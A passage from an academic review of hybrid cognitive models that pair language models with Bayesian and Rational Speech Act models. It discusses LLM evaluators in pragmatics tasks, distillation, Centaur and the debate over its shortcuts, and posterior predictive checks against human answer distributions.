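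The truth evaluator decided whether a reply such as "I'm sorry, we don't have iced tea. We have soda" was true, given the drinks in stock. GPT-4o-mini reliably judged replies of only "yes" or "no" but made more mistakes when the reply also mentioned an alternative. This is surprising, since checking a short list of drinks seems easier than predicting a stranger's preferences.

Part of the explanation may be that errors about truth affect the model's predictions more than errors about utility. In the earlier softmax example with α = 1, iced coffee scored 2 and had a probability of 0.67. If the utility evaluator scores it at 1.9 instead, its probability falls only to 0.64. If the truth evaluator wrongly rejects the iced coffee reply, the probability of iced coffee falls to zero and Chardonnay's triples from 0.09 to 0.27. A few such mistakes could produce the excess of unrelated alternatives.

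Adding the LLM's own replies reduced this excess. Tsvilodub and colleagues suggest that an LLM judges its own proposals more reliably than hand-written ones. Another possible reason is that the LLM rarely proposed offering the Chardonnay, so the evaluator had fewer chances to accept it.

The 2026 paper by Tsvilodub and colleagues found the same weakness in other tasks, mainly with the older GPT-3.5. In one, an LLM wrote descriptions to single out one coloured shape among several, and a second module judged which shapes each description fitted. The LLM often kept adding detail to a description that, according to a human judge, already fitted only the target. In another task, an LLM judged whether a remark broke any of Grice's maxims, such as giving enough information or staying relevant. It flagged almost every maxim as broken, whereas people were much more reluctant to do so. The paper concludes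 that LLMs are better at intuitive judgements than theoretical ones, which people also find harder.

A modeller can avoid the problem by using an ordinary rule to check facts that are already in a list, and keeping the LLM for judgements that no rule captures. Another way is to use the LLM's probabilities for the different meanings of an utterance. *(RSA)^2* (2025), a model of figurative language, uses these probabilities as its literal listener, so a doubtful meaning becomes less probable but remains possible.

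### What the proposers left out

In the full hybrid, GPT-4o-mini proposed ten replies for each vignette, but these did not always include a plain "no" or a list of everything, so Tsvilodub and colleagues added both by hand. These two kinds of reply make up 30% of the human answers, so a model that could not produce them would have fitted poorly. With 50 proposals, the LLM covered every kind of reply by itself, but this required a lot of computation.

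The proposals also contained many near-duplicates, which affect the prediction. If seven of the twelve candidates offer iced coffee, a model that gives every candidate the same score will offer iced coffee 58% of the time. That is close to the human figure of 52%, without any reasoning about usefulness. Duplicates can't explain the whole result, because the version with hand-written replies and LLM-proposed goals offered the best alternative about as often. But they make it harder to tell whether a good fit comes from the scoring or from which replies the LLM tends to generate.

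The LLM's goals were plausible but narrower than people's. When 35 participants listed reasons for asking each question, they often mentioned social ones, such as getting the item for a friend. The LLM's goals were mostly about the item itself and specific preferences, such as dietary restrictions. This probably matters little for choosing between soda and iced coffee, but it could matter more in conversations where the right answer depends on other people.

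### The scaffold and the single prompt

The single prompt contained a worked example set at a barbecue. Someone asks for grilled zucchini, then comes the reasoning that they may want vegetarian food, and then the host offers grilled potatoes. The LLM then had to answer a new question. This is chain-of-thought prompting, in which an LLM is given or writes out intermediate steps before the answer. Here the steps were the hand-built model's reasoning, put into words.

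The single-prompt LLM probably fitted worse partly because people reply differently to the same vignette. Some offer the best alternative, some a similar one and some none. The scaffold can represent this variation because its softmax gives several replies a substantial probability. The single-prompt LLM runs at a low temperature, so its replies barely vary.

Written reasoning also does not reliably improve an LLM's answers. In the 2023 experiments with varying reasons for the question, GPT-3 listed every option in 42% of its answers when it had no example, compared with 3% for people. An explanation of why one option was relevant barely changed this (39%), but an example answer that named only one option reduced it to zero. In the café study, adding an explanation to the example answer raised the JSD from 0.15 to 0.21 for the Qwen model with 32 billion weights and lowered it from 0.24 to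 0.16 for the one with 14 billion, so neither reliably beat the baseline of 0.154.

The scaffold's advantage does not show that people reason through its steps. The scaffold makes many more LLM calls than a single prompt, and Tsvilodub and colleagues acknowledge that the extra computation may account for some of the improvement. Hiding the goal from the LLM when it estimated the question's probability made little difference, and with Qwen it improved the fit. This may be because the LLM already has the question when it proposes goals, so it lists few that the question would rule out.

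There is some direct evidence that people consider the questioner's goals. Fifty participants explained why a particular alternative was reasonable to offer. They mentioned what the questioner wanted in 43% of their explanations, and a feature relevant to that goal, such as a drink being cold and non-alcoholic, in another 20%. They appealed to general similarity in only 21%. However, they were justifying someone else's reply, and they may choose their own replies differently.

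In every vignette, someone asks whether something is available and the answer is no. The vignettes are therefore a narrow test of a method whose main appeal is that it should work in any conversation.

### Newer LLMs

Nobody seems to have published a repeat of the café comparison with a current LLM, but results from Tsvilodub and colleagues (2026) suggest that scaffolds improve accuracy less as LLMs get stronger. The researchers asked 285 people to interpret indirect remarks. For example, when asked how a friend's performance went, someone says only that the friend "sang a song", which suggests that it was dull. In the hybrid model, an LLM identified which maxim the remark seemed to break and proposed interpretations. The hybrid model predicted people's choices better than a single prompt did with GPT-3.5 and a small Llama model, but not with GPT-4o. A version without the maxim step was nearly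 as accurate, so most of the benefit seems to have come from proposing interpretations.

A scaffold can also introduce errors. "Black Bart caused the sheriff to die" suggests something less direct than "Black Bart killed the sheriff", but GPT-3.5 alone almost always chose the ordinary interpretation for both kinds of sentence. A hybrid that checked whether the speaker could have used a simpler phrase got about 80% of each kind right, so it was better than GPT-3.5 alone on the "caused to die" kind but worse on the "killed" kind.

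In *Assertion and Belief*, Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested 12 recent LLMs, including Claude Haiku 5.5 and several versions of Google's Gemma 4, on sentences such as "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is." Both halves can be true, yet it is absurd to assert them together, a puzzle known as Moore's paradox. Like people, the LLMs generally rated these sentences as more sensible than contradictions and less sensible than ordinary sentences. The LLMs accepted the sentences much more often when the speaker was only reading the first half aloud from a worksheet, so they were not simply reacting to the wording.

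Zheng and colleagues then asked each LLM separately for the three parts of RSA: whether a sentence is true in a situation, how likely a speaker in that situation is to say it, and which situations a listener should infer from it. In RSA, the listener's inferences follow from the speaker's choices, but for most of the LLMs they did not. For example, many LLMs judged that someone who has seen good evidence that a glass walkway is safe, but still doesn't believe it, would say "The skywalk is not safe" and would not say "The skywalk is safe, but I don't believe that it is." Yet when given the second sentence, the same LLMs accepted this situation as an explanation for it.

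Such mismatches became more common when the LLMs reasoned before answering. Of the situations in which an LLM's speaker would not say the paradoxical sentence, its listener accepted 2% to 34% without reasoning, depending on the model family, and 27% to 58% with it. A hybrid that takes only the speaker's probabilities from the LLM and computes the listener with Bayes' rule can't produce this mismatch. It is unclear whether that makes the hybrid more human-like, because Zheng and colleagues compared the LLMs' speakers with the LLMs' own listeners, not with human listeners.

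## Training the neural part on symbolic models and on human choices

The LLMs in the models of conversation were already trained, and the researchers only wrote prompts for them. Researchers can also train a network for its part in a model. Some train it on examples generated by a symbolic model and some on records of people's choices. Lake and colleagues use both, one after the other.

### Distilling a Bayesian model

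To distil a Bayesian model into a network, a researcher repeats these steps many thousands of times:

1. Draw a hypothesis from the prior, such as "multiples of 10".
2. Use it to generate a few examples, along with a question and its correct answer.
3. Give the network the examples and the question, but not the hypothesis.
4. Adjust the network's weights so that the correct answer becomes more probable.

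The network's answers approach those of Bayes' rule, even though nobody computes a posterior at any step. The two-hypothesis version of the number game shows why. If the network sees one example per round, that example will be 60 in about 400 of 10,000 rounds. As before, the hidden set will be the multiples of 10 in about 250 of these rounds and the even numbers in the other 150.

If the question is whether 52 belongs to the set, the network receives the same input in all 400 rounds. It therefore gives the same probability of "yes", p, each time, and "yes" is correct in 150 of them. The penalty in each round is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the correct answer, so the average penalty is

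−0.375 × ln(p) − 0.625 × ln(1 − p)

This is 0.69 for p = 0.5 and 0.74 for p = 0.2. It is lowest, at 0.66, for p = 0.375, which is also the answer from Bayes' rule. The mix of rounds that produce a 60 already reflects the prior and the likelihood. A network that matches the frequencies of the answers has therefore learned the posterior predictive distribution, which is the average of all the hypotheses' predictions, weighted by their posterior probabilities.

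A real network only approximates this, because most sets of examples never come up in training and the network has to generalize from similar ones. Lake and colleagues used 100,000 rounds to distil Tenenbaum's full model. On 51 new sets of numbers, the network's probabilities correlated with the model's at 0.997. After training, the weights stay fixed, and the network answers in a single pass without summing over hypotheses.

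### Adding human answers

A distilled network is a fast copy of the Bayesian model, so it makes the same errors. Lake and colleagues therefore trained it further on human answers and kept the weights that best predicted a separate set of answers. In this second stage, the network can depart from the original prior and likelihood, and even from Bayesian inference.

They used the same design, with 30 million weights, for the number game and three other tasks:

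- For the logical concepts, people learned rules about sets of coloured shapes, such as "the largest blue object in the set".
- For the Shepard concepts, named after the psychologist Roger Shepard, they sorted eight objects that differed in shape, colour and size into two categories.
- For the compositional rules, they learned instructions in made-up words. If "dax" means red and "zup" means yellow, for example, then "dax blicket zup" means red, yellow, red.

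The table gives the log-likelihood of human answers not used in training. Values closer to zero are better, and only values in the same column are comparable.

| Model | Number concepts | Logical concepts | Shepard concepts | Compositional rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian model | −31,332.6 | −79,023.3 | −5,554.4 | |
| Network, distillation only | −31,435.7 | −77,249.9 | −5,601.1 | −466.4 |
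| Network, human answers only | −31,465.2 | −106,926.3 | −5,924.7 | −1,653.6 |
| Network, both stages | −28,157.9 | −69,423.8 | −5,260.8 | −343.6 |

The network with both stages predicted people best in every task. In the number game, its probabilities correlated with people's answers at 0.81, compared with 0.66 for the Bayesian model and 0.54 for the network without distillation. Distillation makes up for the shortage of human data. For the compositional rules, the researchers had answers from only 166 people to tune 30 million weights.

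Some of these tests are easier than they look, because most of the held-out answers about logical concepts concerned concepts that also appeared in the tuning data, with different examples. But tuning also improved the score on the 11 concepts missing from that data, by 482 to 618 points depending on the training run. For the Shepard concepts, Lake and colleagues also tuned a network on one study and tested it on a study from six years later, with different instructions and participants. This network scored −5,331, close to the −5,299 of a network tuned on the later study itself and well ahead of distillation alone (−5,566).

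### Refitting the Bayesian model instead

The gain might come from fitting human data rather than from using a neural network. Tenenbaum's model is simple enough to fit in the same way, so Lake and colleagues tried two versions of it on the same data.

| Model of the number game | Fitted parameters | Log-likelihood | Correlation | RMSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refitted prior | 5,085 | −31,419.3 | 0.67 | 0.301 |
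| Refitted prior and likelihood | 518,569 | −28,736.7 | 0.78 | 0.166 |
| Network, both stages | 30 million | −28,157.9 | 0.81 | 0.153 |

Refitting the prior made almost no difference, so the original model's errors do not come only from how plausible it makes each hypothesis at the start. Refitting the likelihood as well achieved about four fifths of the network's gain in log-likelihood. Most of the improvement in this task is therefore possible without a neural network, but refitting the likelihood makes the model much less readable, because a hypothesis that began as "multiples of 10" can now give any probability to any number. Most Bayesian models are also too complex to refit like this.

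### What the tuned networks learned

To see what tuning had changed, Lake and colleagues approximated the network's answers with a weighted mixture of a few of the original hypotheses. After 66 and 78, the Bayesian model gives "multiples of 6" a posterior of 0.53 and "even numbers" only 0.05. In the tuned network, "even numbers" has a weight of 0.46, which is closer to how people answer. After 8, 80 and 48, the Bayesian model gives "multiples of 8" a posterior of 0.89. The tuned network's weight is divided mainly between "multiples of 8" (0.26), "numbers ending in 8" (0.24) and "even numbers" (0.17). The Bayesian model rules out "numbers ending in 8" because 80 doesn't end in 8, but people seem to tolerate the exception.

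The network did not predict that people would also accept all the other numbers in the 80s. The method of analysis is limited too, because it can only describe the network in terms of the old hypotheses and may miss new ones.

Tuning also shifted the networks towards simpler rules in the logical and Shepard tasks. It did not improve accuracy on the logical task, where the network gave 69% correct answers both before and after tuning, compared with 78% for people. In simulations of the Shepard task, the tuned network reproduced the gap between younger and older adults but was more accurate than either group. It scored 87% and 78%, while younger and older adults scored 79% and 66%.

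People's mistakes are clearest in the compositional task. In 24% of their errors, people gave one colour for each word, as if no word could stand for an operation. The same pattern accounted for 10% of the distilled network's errors and 44% of the tuned network's. One made-up word reversed the order of its neighbours, and in 23% of their errors with it, people kept the original order, compared with 0% for the distilled network and 7% for the tuned one. Tuning therefore introduced both error patterns without anyone designing them in, but it made the first more common than it was among people's errors and left the second less common.

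Lake and colleagues do not claim that children develop in these two stages, starting out as near-ideal reasoners and then picking up human habits. They suggest that a model of development should start from plausible innate structure and learn from records of what children experience, such as video from head-mounted cameras.

### Using LLMs to produce the training data

Distillation still requires someone to write down a prior. Akshay Jagadish and colleagues instead get the prior from an LLM, in work from 2024 and 2025 that Lake and colleagues build on. The LLM generates realistic learning tasks, and a network trains on them. For example, a task could list mushrooms with their size, colour and smell, and whether each is edible. The network's prior then consists of the regularities the tasks share, such as how often a single feature is enough to determine the category.

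This fits the idea that people's expectations reflect the world they live in. However, the prior is only as realistic as the LLM's tasks, and researchers can't inspect it directly or change one assumption in it. With a Bayesian model, they can distil two rival priors into separate networks, tune both on the same answers, and see which predicts people better.

Zhang and colleagues used their LLM-written probabilistic programs to train an LLM itself. Each program computes a posterior on a scale from 0 to 100. A small LLM (Llama-3-8B or Qwen-2-7B) then learns to give the numbers on that scale the same probabilities, by reducing

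loss = −sum over k of pₖ × log(LLM's probability of the number k)

where pₖ is the program's probability for k. Unlike Lake and colleagues' distillation, this requires computing the posterior first. Zhang and colleagues also tried training on single random outcomes, which are noisier but so cheap that they could generate hundreds of times as many examples.

After training on posteriors, the LLMs came much closer to the programs' answers, even for patterns of wins and losses that were not in the training data. Training on sports also improved their answers to questions about healthcare. Training on whole distributions worked better than training on their averages. The LLMs' answers to questions about sports also moved closer to people's, although the training data contained no human answers.

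The trained LLM accepts ordinary text and no longer needs a program to answer. But this means there is no program to read, and its answers to related questions are not guaranteed to be consistent. Zhang and colleagues checked consistency in one case, using eight versions of a scenario in which the results made an athlete called Jamal look stronger in each version than in the one before. The trained LLM's estimate of his strength kept rising through the last version, while the original LLM's levelled off.

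### Centaur

Centaur learned from human choices without any symbolic model. In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) compiled Psych-101, a dataset of 10.7 million choices by 60,092 people in 160 psychology experiments. They turned each participant's session into text, with the instructions, what the participant saw, each response and any feedback. They made Centaur by fine-tuning Llama-3.1-70B, the LLM also used in the Model Synthesis Architecture, to predict the responses. They kept the original weights fixed and trained a small set of added weights, equal to 0.15% of the total.

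The table shows the average negative log-likelihood per response, so lower is better. A value of 0.44 means that the model typically gave a probability of exp(−0.44) = 0.64 to the person's response.

| Test | Centaur | Llama without tuning | Specialized cognitive models |
|---|---|---|---|
| New participants in familiar experiments | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| Familiar task with a new story (magic carpets instead of spaceships) | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
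| Choice between three options instead of two | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| Logical reasoning, a subject missing from the training data | 1.65 | 1.92 | |

With new participants, Centaur did better than the specialized model in all but one experiment. The new story is a mild change. The specialized model in the third row transferred badly to three options, so it was easy to beat. In logical reasoning, Centaur improved on Llama but still typically gave people's responses a probability of only 0.19.

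Binz, Akata and colleagues later assembled a larger collection, Psych-201, with data from 208,021 people (*Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, 2026). On tasks outside its training data, Centaur again predicted people's behavior better than the LLM it came from, by an average of 0.28 standard deviations. Most other LLMs became slightly worse at predicting people's behavior when developers trained them to follow instructions or to reason, and this loss was larger in newer models. This is a reason to start from an LLM trained only to predict text, although most of the hybrids in earlier sections used LLMs trained as assistants.

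Centaur has not learned how one person's behaviour carries over between tasks, because Psych-101 does not link a participant's data across experiments. In *Cross-Centaur*, Asano, Suganuma and colleagues (2026) collected data from 591 people who each did several of 12 tasks, and trained an LLM to predict a person's choices in one task from their choices in another. When this LLM predicted choices involving risk or delay from a different type of task, its loss was 0.720, compared with 0.735 for an LLM not tuned on human choices. Centaur did worse than both, with a loss of 0.802. Tuning on a large collection of experiments can therefore make an LLM worse at a kind of prediction the collection does not cover.

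### The dispute over shortcuts

When Centaur predicts a participant's fiftieth choice, its input includes the previous 49. People often repeat or alternate their choices, so a model could predict them fairly well without using any information about the task. Xie and Zhu (2025) argue in *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks* that much of Centaur's advantage comes from such patterns. They found that Centaur could beat specialized models even without a description of the task, but that it did worse than specialized models on other tasks when its input left out the earlier choices.

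Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, altered the input for the four tasks on which Centaur had done best. Centaur still beat the specialized models on all four when it was given no instructions and when it was instructed always to answer J. When only the sequence of choices remained, it beat them on two. Liu and Ding conclude that Centaur relies on superficial statistical cues and does not truly understand instructions.

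The results do not fully support that conclusion. Every alteration made the predictions worse, so Centaur was using some of what the researchers removed. Without the instructions, the text still described the options and rewards on each trial, and a person could work out much of the task from those. In the misleading version, the participant in the transcript was plainly not pressing J every time, so anyone predicting that participant's next choice would have good reason to disregard the instruction.

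Oh and Gobet (2026), in *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, ran a broader test with 27 experiments. They did not use Centaur itself, but eight smaller LLMs that they had tuned on the same data. They measured how much of a model's advantage over guessing survives a change to its input:

retention = (ln k − loss with altered input) / (ln k − loss with full input)

Here k is the number of possible responses, and ln k is the loss from guessing. With two responses, ln k is 0.69, so if the loss rises from 0.49 to 0.59, the retention is 0.10 / 0.20 = 0.5.

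| Input | Average retention |
|---|---|
| Full text | 1.00 |
| No instructions | 0.84 |
| Vague placeholders, such as "some points", for what people saw and the feedback they received | −0.12 |
| Earlier choices only | −0.26 |

So these models use the content of the task. Earlier choices alone are not enough on average, although they are enough in the two tasks of this kind that Xie and Zhu had examined. A model with no useful information could score zero by giving every response the same probability. A negative score means that the model gave too much probability to responses people didn't choose, perhaps because its training data had no such placeholders. The test therefore doesn't show how well a model could predict people from their earlier choices if it were trained only on those choices.

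Oh and Gobet also shuffled the order of earlier trials. This hardly changed the model's predictions in a task where people pick the odd one out of three unrelated objects, but it changed them in a task where each offer depends on the previous answer. A model that has learned how the tasks work should produce both results.

Binz and colleagues do not seem to have published a direct reply to these criticisms. Centaur's results on unseen tasks in Psych-201 suggest that it did not merely memorize its training experiments. The results do not show how much it relies on earlier choices, because the session text for these tasks also includes them. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) and *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) separately argue that matching human behaviour does not make Centaur a model of cognition.

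### From predicting choices to simulating people

A model can predict a participant's next choice well and still fail to behave like a person when it simulates a whole session. During prediction, the model receives the participant's real earlier choices as input, but during simulation it receives its own, so an early mistake becomes part of the input for every later choice.

The evidence on Centaur is mixed. When Binz and colleagues used it to simulate a task in which people choose repeatedly between two options with uncertain rewards, its average score was close to people's (54.1 against 52.8). *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (2025) found that Centaur's simulations were less convincing than its predictions, including in that task. In another task, some simulated participants never adapted when the better option changed partway through. In a card-sorting test outside its training data, Centaur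 kept applying outdated rules more often than people do, and a specialized model predicted and simulated people's choices better.

### A smaller model trained on the same kind of data

Binz and Schulz, two of Centaur's creators, have since built a much smaller alternative called CORE (*A small cognitive core explains human behavior at scale*, 2026). CORE is a network made of a stack of memories. Each memory stores the difference between its input and what it already predicted, and the current context determines how quickly it learns and forgets. They trained CORE on 7 million choices from 137 experiments in Psych-201. On held-out sessions, its total loss was 262,572, compared with 389,151 for Centaur, which has roughly 100,000 times as many weights.

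CORE's psychological principles may not explain all of its advantage over Centaur. A standard network of similar size, trained on the same choices but without those principles, had a loss of 329,043, nearly halfway from Centaur's to CORE's, perhaps because Centaur's training data covered fewer of the experiments. CORE also beat this standard network in all 62 studies, which is better evidence for its design than the comparison with Centaur.

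In simulations, CORE reproduced 50 of 67 effects from the original studies, including all 11 on exploration but only 7 of 12 on language and social judgement. Binz and Schulz think it did worse on language and social judgement because it has learned only from psychology experiments. An LLM's general knowledge is therefore most likely to be worth using in tasks that depend on the meaning of words or on everyday life.

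### Which networks could be components

A distilled network that has not yet been trained on human answers is the easiest to build into a larger model, because its output has a definite meaning, the posterior predictive probability, and it is fast enough to run thousands of times within that model. However, it works only for the family of tasks it was trained on.

Tuning a network on human answers makes it better at predicting people, but can make it less useful as part of a larger model, because those answers include slips and guesses. Suppose someone is 95% sure that 20 belongs to a set, but answers at random one time in five. They will say yes 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 86% of the time, and a tuned network will learn to predict 0.86. If the larger model uses this figure as the person's degree of belief and adds the same random answers again, its prediction falls to 0.79. A modeller who uses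 a tuned network should therefore either take its output as the final prediction or leave the noise out of the rest of the model.

Zhang and colleagues' LLMs could evaluate situations described in ordinary language, which the distilled networks can't do. But the LLMs have learned to match programs rather than people, so a modeller would first have to compare them with human judgements on the step being modelled.

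Centaur is harder to fit inside another model. It predicts a person's final choice, but a model of the barista needs the result of a particular step, such as an estimate of how much a customer would like iced coffee. Centaur also predicts best when it has a record of the person's earlier choices, which a barista doesn't have for a new customer.

Centaur is more useful as a benchmark for simpler models. Binz and colleagues studied people choosing between two products on the basis of expert ratings, and looked for choices that Centaur predicted but a readable model did not. The readable model counted the positive ratings and used the most reliable expert's rating only to break ties. The choices it missed suggested that people weigh both considerations together, and a model that did so fitted about as well as Centaur. Oh and Gobet also recommend using LLMs like Centaur to estimate how predictable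 people's choices are, but trust the estimates only for the kinds of experiments in the training data. Their models' losses ranged from 0.51 to 0.54 on those kinds of experiments, but from 0.79 to 1.03 on 18 new experiments.

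## Comparing a language model's predictions with the full spread of human answers

Centaur learned from records of human choices, but the LLMs in most hybrids did not. A modeller who uses such an LLM as an evaluator assumes that its probabilities can stand in for people's judgements. In *Bayesian Statistical Modeling with Predictors from LLMs*, Franke, Tsvilodub and Carcassi (2024) tested this assumption with the methods that cognitive scientists use to criticize their own models. They chose a task simple enough for the Rational Speech Act (RSA) model to serve as a comparison.

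### Why the target is a distribution

Developers usually test LLMs by counting correct answers. This makes sense for arithmetic, but in many tasks people split between several answers, and a cognitive model has to predict the split. Suppose 55% of people choose one object and 45% choose another. If the first object counts as correct, a model that always chooses it gets a perfect score, even though it gives zero probability to the object that 45% of people chose.

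LLMs also differ from most psychological models in what they predict. A psychologist usually compares conditions, using many items to represent each one. A memory study, for example, might compare learning with and without rehearsal, using different words as items. The psychologist's model predicts the effect of rehearsal and treats differences between words as random variation. An LLM computes the probability of the next token after a particular text, so each of its predictions is about a single item. Franke and colleagues therefore asked whether these item-level predictions are right and how to combine them into a prediction for a whole condition.

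### The experiment

The task was a reference game like the one with the blue square, but described in words, so that people and LLMs received nearly the same text. In one production trial, the objects were a blue triangle with spades, a blue circle with stripes and a blue triangle with stripes. The participant had to choose one of four words to make a friend pick out the blue circle. There were three kinds of answer:

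- The target, "circle", is true only of the right object.
- The competitor, "stripes", is true of the right object but also of one of the triangles.
- The distractors, "spades" and "triangle", are false of the right object.

In an interpretation trial, the participant guessed which object a friend meant. For example, the friend says "circle" when the objects are a green circle with dots, a green circle with spades and a green hexagon with dots. The target is the circle with dots, because a friend who meant the other circle could have said "spades". The circle with spades is the competitor and the hexagon is the distractor.

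There were 100 items, which differed in their colours, shapes and textures and in the order of the options. Each of the 302 participants did two production trials and then two interpretation trials, with items drawn at random. This gave about 600 answers in each condition, but only about six per item. The parameters of the fitted RSA model imply that people's answers divided roughly as follows:

| Condition | Target | Competitor | Distractor |
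|---|---|---|---|
| Production | 83% | 13% | 4% |
| Interpretation | 53% | 42% | 5% |

People usually chose the best word, but they were much less consistent when interpreting one. An earlier version with pictures, by Ciyang Qing and Michael Franke, had similar results (88% targets in production and 49% in interpretation), but participants almost never chose distractors. People may have answered the text version less carefully.

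### How to score an answer

The score of an answer is the sum of the log-probabilities that the LLM gives to its tokens:

S = log P(token 1 | task) + log P(token 2 | task and token 1) + ...

Long answers tend to have lower totals, so Franke and colleagues divided each total by the number of tokens. Suppose one answer is a single token with a probability of 0.2, and another has two tokens with probabilities of 0.3 and 0.5. With natural logarithms, the totals are −1.61 and −1.90, so the short answer scores higher. Dividing by the number of tokens raises the longer answer's score to −0.95, above the short answer's −1.61. The correction made little difference in this experiment because most options had the same number of tokens.

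A softmax then turns the scores into probabilities, and an error term allows for random answers:

P(answer) = (1 − ε) × exp(α × S of answer) / [sum over answers of exp(α × S)] + ε / 3

Here ε is the probability that someone picks one of the three kinds of answer at random. The RSA model also needs this term because without it, distractors would have a probability of zero, and a single person who chose one would refute the model. With ε = 0.12, distractors have a probability of 0.04. The researchers estimated α and ε separately for each condition.

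A researcher can also ask the LLM for its answer instead of reading its probabilities. Cho (2026), in *Evaluating Pragmatic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, compared the two methods on 60 pairs of words. People readily infer "not all" from "some", but they are less likely to infer "not hot" from "warm". Cho found the same gradation in LLMs only with some combinations of LLM and prompt. Scores from the two methods were only weakly correlated, typically at 0.10 to 0.25. Cho used small LLMs that are now old, so the exact figures may not hold for larger or newer ones, but they show that results can depend heavily on the scoring method.

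### Three ways to predict a condition

Franke and colleagues compared three ways to get from item scores to a prediction for a condition:

- **Average the scores.** Take each kind of answer's average score over all items, then apply the softmax to the averages.
- **Average the probabilities.** Apply the softmax to each item, then average the resulting probabilities.
- **Average the winners.** Count the share of items in which each kind of answer has the highest score, raise the shares to the power α, and rescale them to add up to one.

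Suppose there are only two items and two kinds of answer, with α = 1 and no random errors:

| | Target's score | Competitor's score | Target's probability | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Item 1 | −1 | −3 | 0.88 | Target |
| Item 2 | −2 | −1 | 0.27 | Competitor |
| Average | −1.5 | −2 | 0.57 | Each wins half |

Averaging the scores leaves the target half a point ahead, which the softmax turns into a probability of 0.62. Averaging the probabilities gives 0.57, and averaging the winners gives 0.50.

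The methods also respond differently to α. With α = 5, averaging the scores gives the target a probability of 0.92, because the softmax magnifies its small average lead. Averaging the probabilities gives 0.50, because each item's probability is now close to 0 or 1, which makes the method almost the same as counting winners. The average of the winners stays at 0.50, since equal shares remain equal when raised to any power. Unequal shares do change with α. For example, if the target wins 80% of the items, α = 0.43 reduces its predicted share to 64%.

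### Posterior predictive p-values

Franke and colleagues put a number on the posterior predictive check in four steps:

1. Draw values of α and ε from their posterior.
2. Use them to simulate a data set of the same size as the real one.
3. Calculate how probable the simulated and the real data are under the model.
4. Repeat many times, and find the share of simulations that are at least as improbable as the real data.

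This share is the posterior predictive p-value. A value near 0.5 means the real data look typical of what the model produces, while a value near zero means the model almost never produces data as improbable as the real data. The researchers took values below 0.05 as a sign that the model had failed.

For example, suppose a model predicts that each of six people has a 50% chance of choosing the target. The probability that all six choose it is 1/64. The only other result as improbable is that nobody chooses it, so the p-value for either result is 2/64, or about 0.03. If four of the six choose the target, the p-value is about 0.69.

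Suppose five of six people choose the target on some item. A model that gives the target a probability of 0.83 assigns this result a probability of 0.40, while one that gives the target 0.1 assigns it 0.00005. An item-level test multiplies the probabilities of the results on all 100 items, so a few badly wrong predictions can make a model fail.

### Results for GPT-3.5 and LLaMA 2

The main LLM was text-davinci-003, a version of GPT-3.5. The table shows the p-values.

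| Model | Production | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| RSA, by item | 0.29 | 0.21 |
| RSA, by condition | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| GPT-3.5, by item | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| GPT-3.5, average scores | 0.49 | 0.00 |
| GPT-3.5, average probabilities | 0.61 | 0.00 |
| GPT-3.5, average winners | 0.48 | 0.50 |

The RSA model passed at both levels, although it makes the same prediction for every item in a condition. People's answers varied between items, but no more than expected by chance. If everyone has an 83% chance of choosing the target and each item gets six answers, about 33 of 100 items will have six target choices, and about seven will have three or fewer. With so few answers per item, the experiment could easily have missed real differences between items, such as a preference for naming shapes over colours.

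GPT-3.5 failed at the item level because it predicted large differences that the human answers did not show. On some production items, it clearly favoured a wrong word. The fitted α for production was only 0.51, which lowers the odds given by a two-point lead in score from 7.4:1 to 2.8:1, but even these flattened predictions did not match the human answers.

At the condition level, all three methods passed for production, but only averaging the winners passed for interpretation. The other two predicted too many target choices and too few competitor choices. Averaging the scores probably failed because α scales every gap between scores by the same factor. People chose the target and the competitor almost equally often, but seldom chose the distractor. A smaller α would bring the target and competitor closer together, but it would also bring the distractor closer to both, and ε can only make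 distractor choices more common.

Franke and colleagues then ran the same tests on six versions of Meta's LLaMA 2, a base model and a model further trained for chat at each of three sizes (7, 13 and 70 billion weights). The table shows how many of the six passed.

| Method | Production | Interpretation | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| By item | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Average scores | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| Average probabilities | 0 | 1 | 0 |
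| Average winners | 5 | 1 | 1 |

Only the chat model with 13 billion parameters passed both conditions with the same method. Greater size did not help, since the largest chat model was the only one to fail the production condition with every method.

A pass at the condition level is weaker evidence than it looks, and less informative than a failure, because the model has two adjustable parameters for each condition and only three kinds of answer to fit. Franke and colleagues point out that, apart from the limits set by the priors, the RSA model could match any data in which targets are at least as common as competitors, and competitors at least as common as distractors. Averaging the winners is similarly flexible. For example, the smallest chat model passed the production test with α = 14.7. With an exponent that large, the target need only have won about 1.2 times as many items as the competitor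 to match the human data, in which people chose the target more than six times as often.

### Right for the wrong reasons

Where an LLM did match the conditions, Franke and colleagues describe it as "right for the wrong reasons". For example, 80% of people might choose the target on each of 100 items, while an LLM scores the target highest on 80 items and the competitor highest on the other 20. Taking the top-scoring answer as the prediction for each item gives the correct overall rate of 80%. But it also predicts that everyone chooses the target on the first 80 items and no one does on the other 20, which is wrong for every item.

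This matters for hybrids because they use an LLM on one item at a time. If the LLM wrongly predicts what one customer would like, the error affects the barista's reply before averaging can cancel it out.

Standard benchmarks also check only whether an LLM's top-scoring answer to each item is right and average the results, which can hide how the LLM will behave in use. Franke and colleagues give the example of an LLM that scores the right answer very slightly higher than the wrong one on 80% of items and far lower on the rest. If it always gives the top-scoring answer, its accuracy is 80%. If it instead draws answers in proportion to their probabilities, it is right about half the time on the 80% and almost never on the rest, so its accuracy is about 40%.

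### Newer models on single items

GPT-3.5 and LLaMA 2 are now mainly of historical interest, and nobody seems to have repeated the experiment with a newer LLM. In the closest recent test, *Humans and LLMs Diverge on Probabilistic Inferences*, Kamath, Madathil and colleagues (2026) used a different task. They asked people to rate, from 0 to 100, how likely one event was to follow from another, such as worse traffic than usual after an accident on the highway. They collected 25 to 30 answers for each of 210 items, far more per item than in the reference game. They then put each item 30 times to eight reasoning models, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

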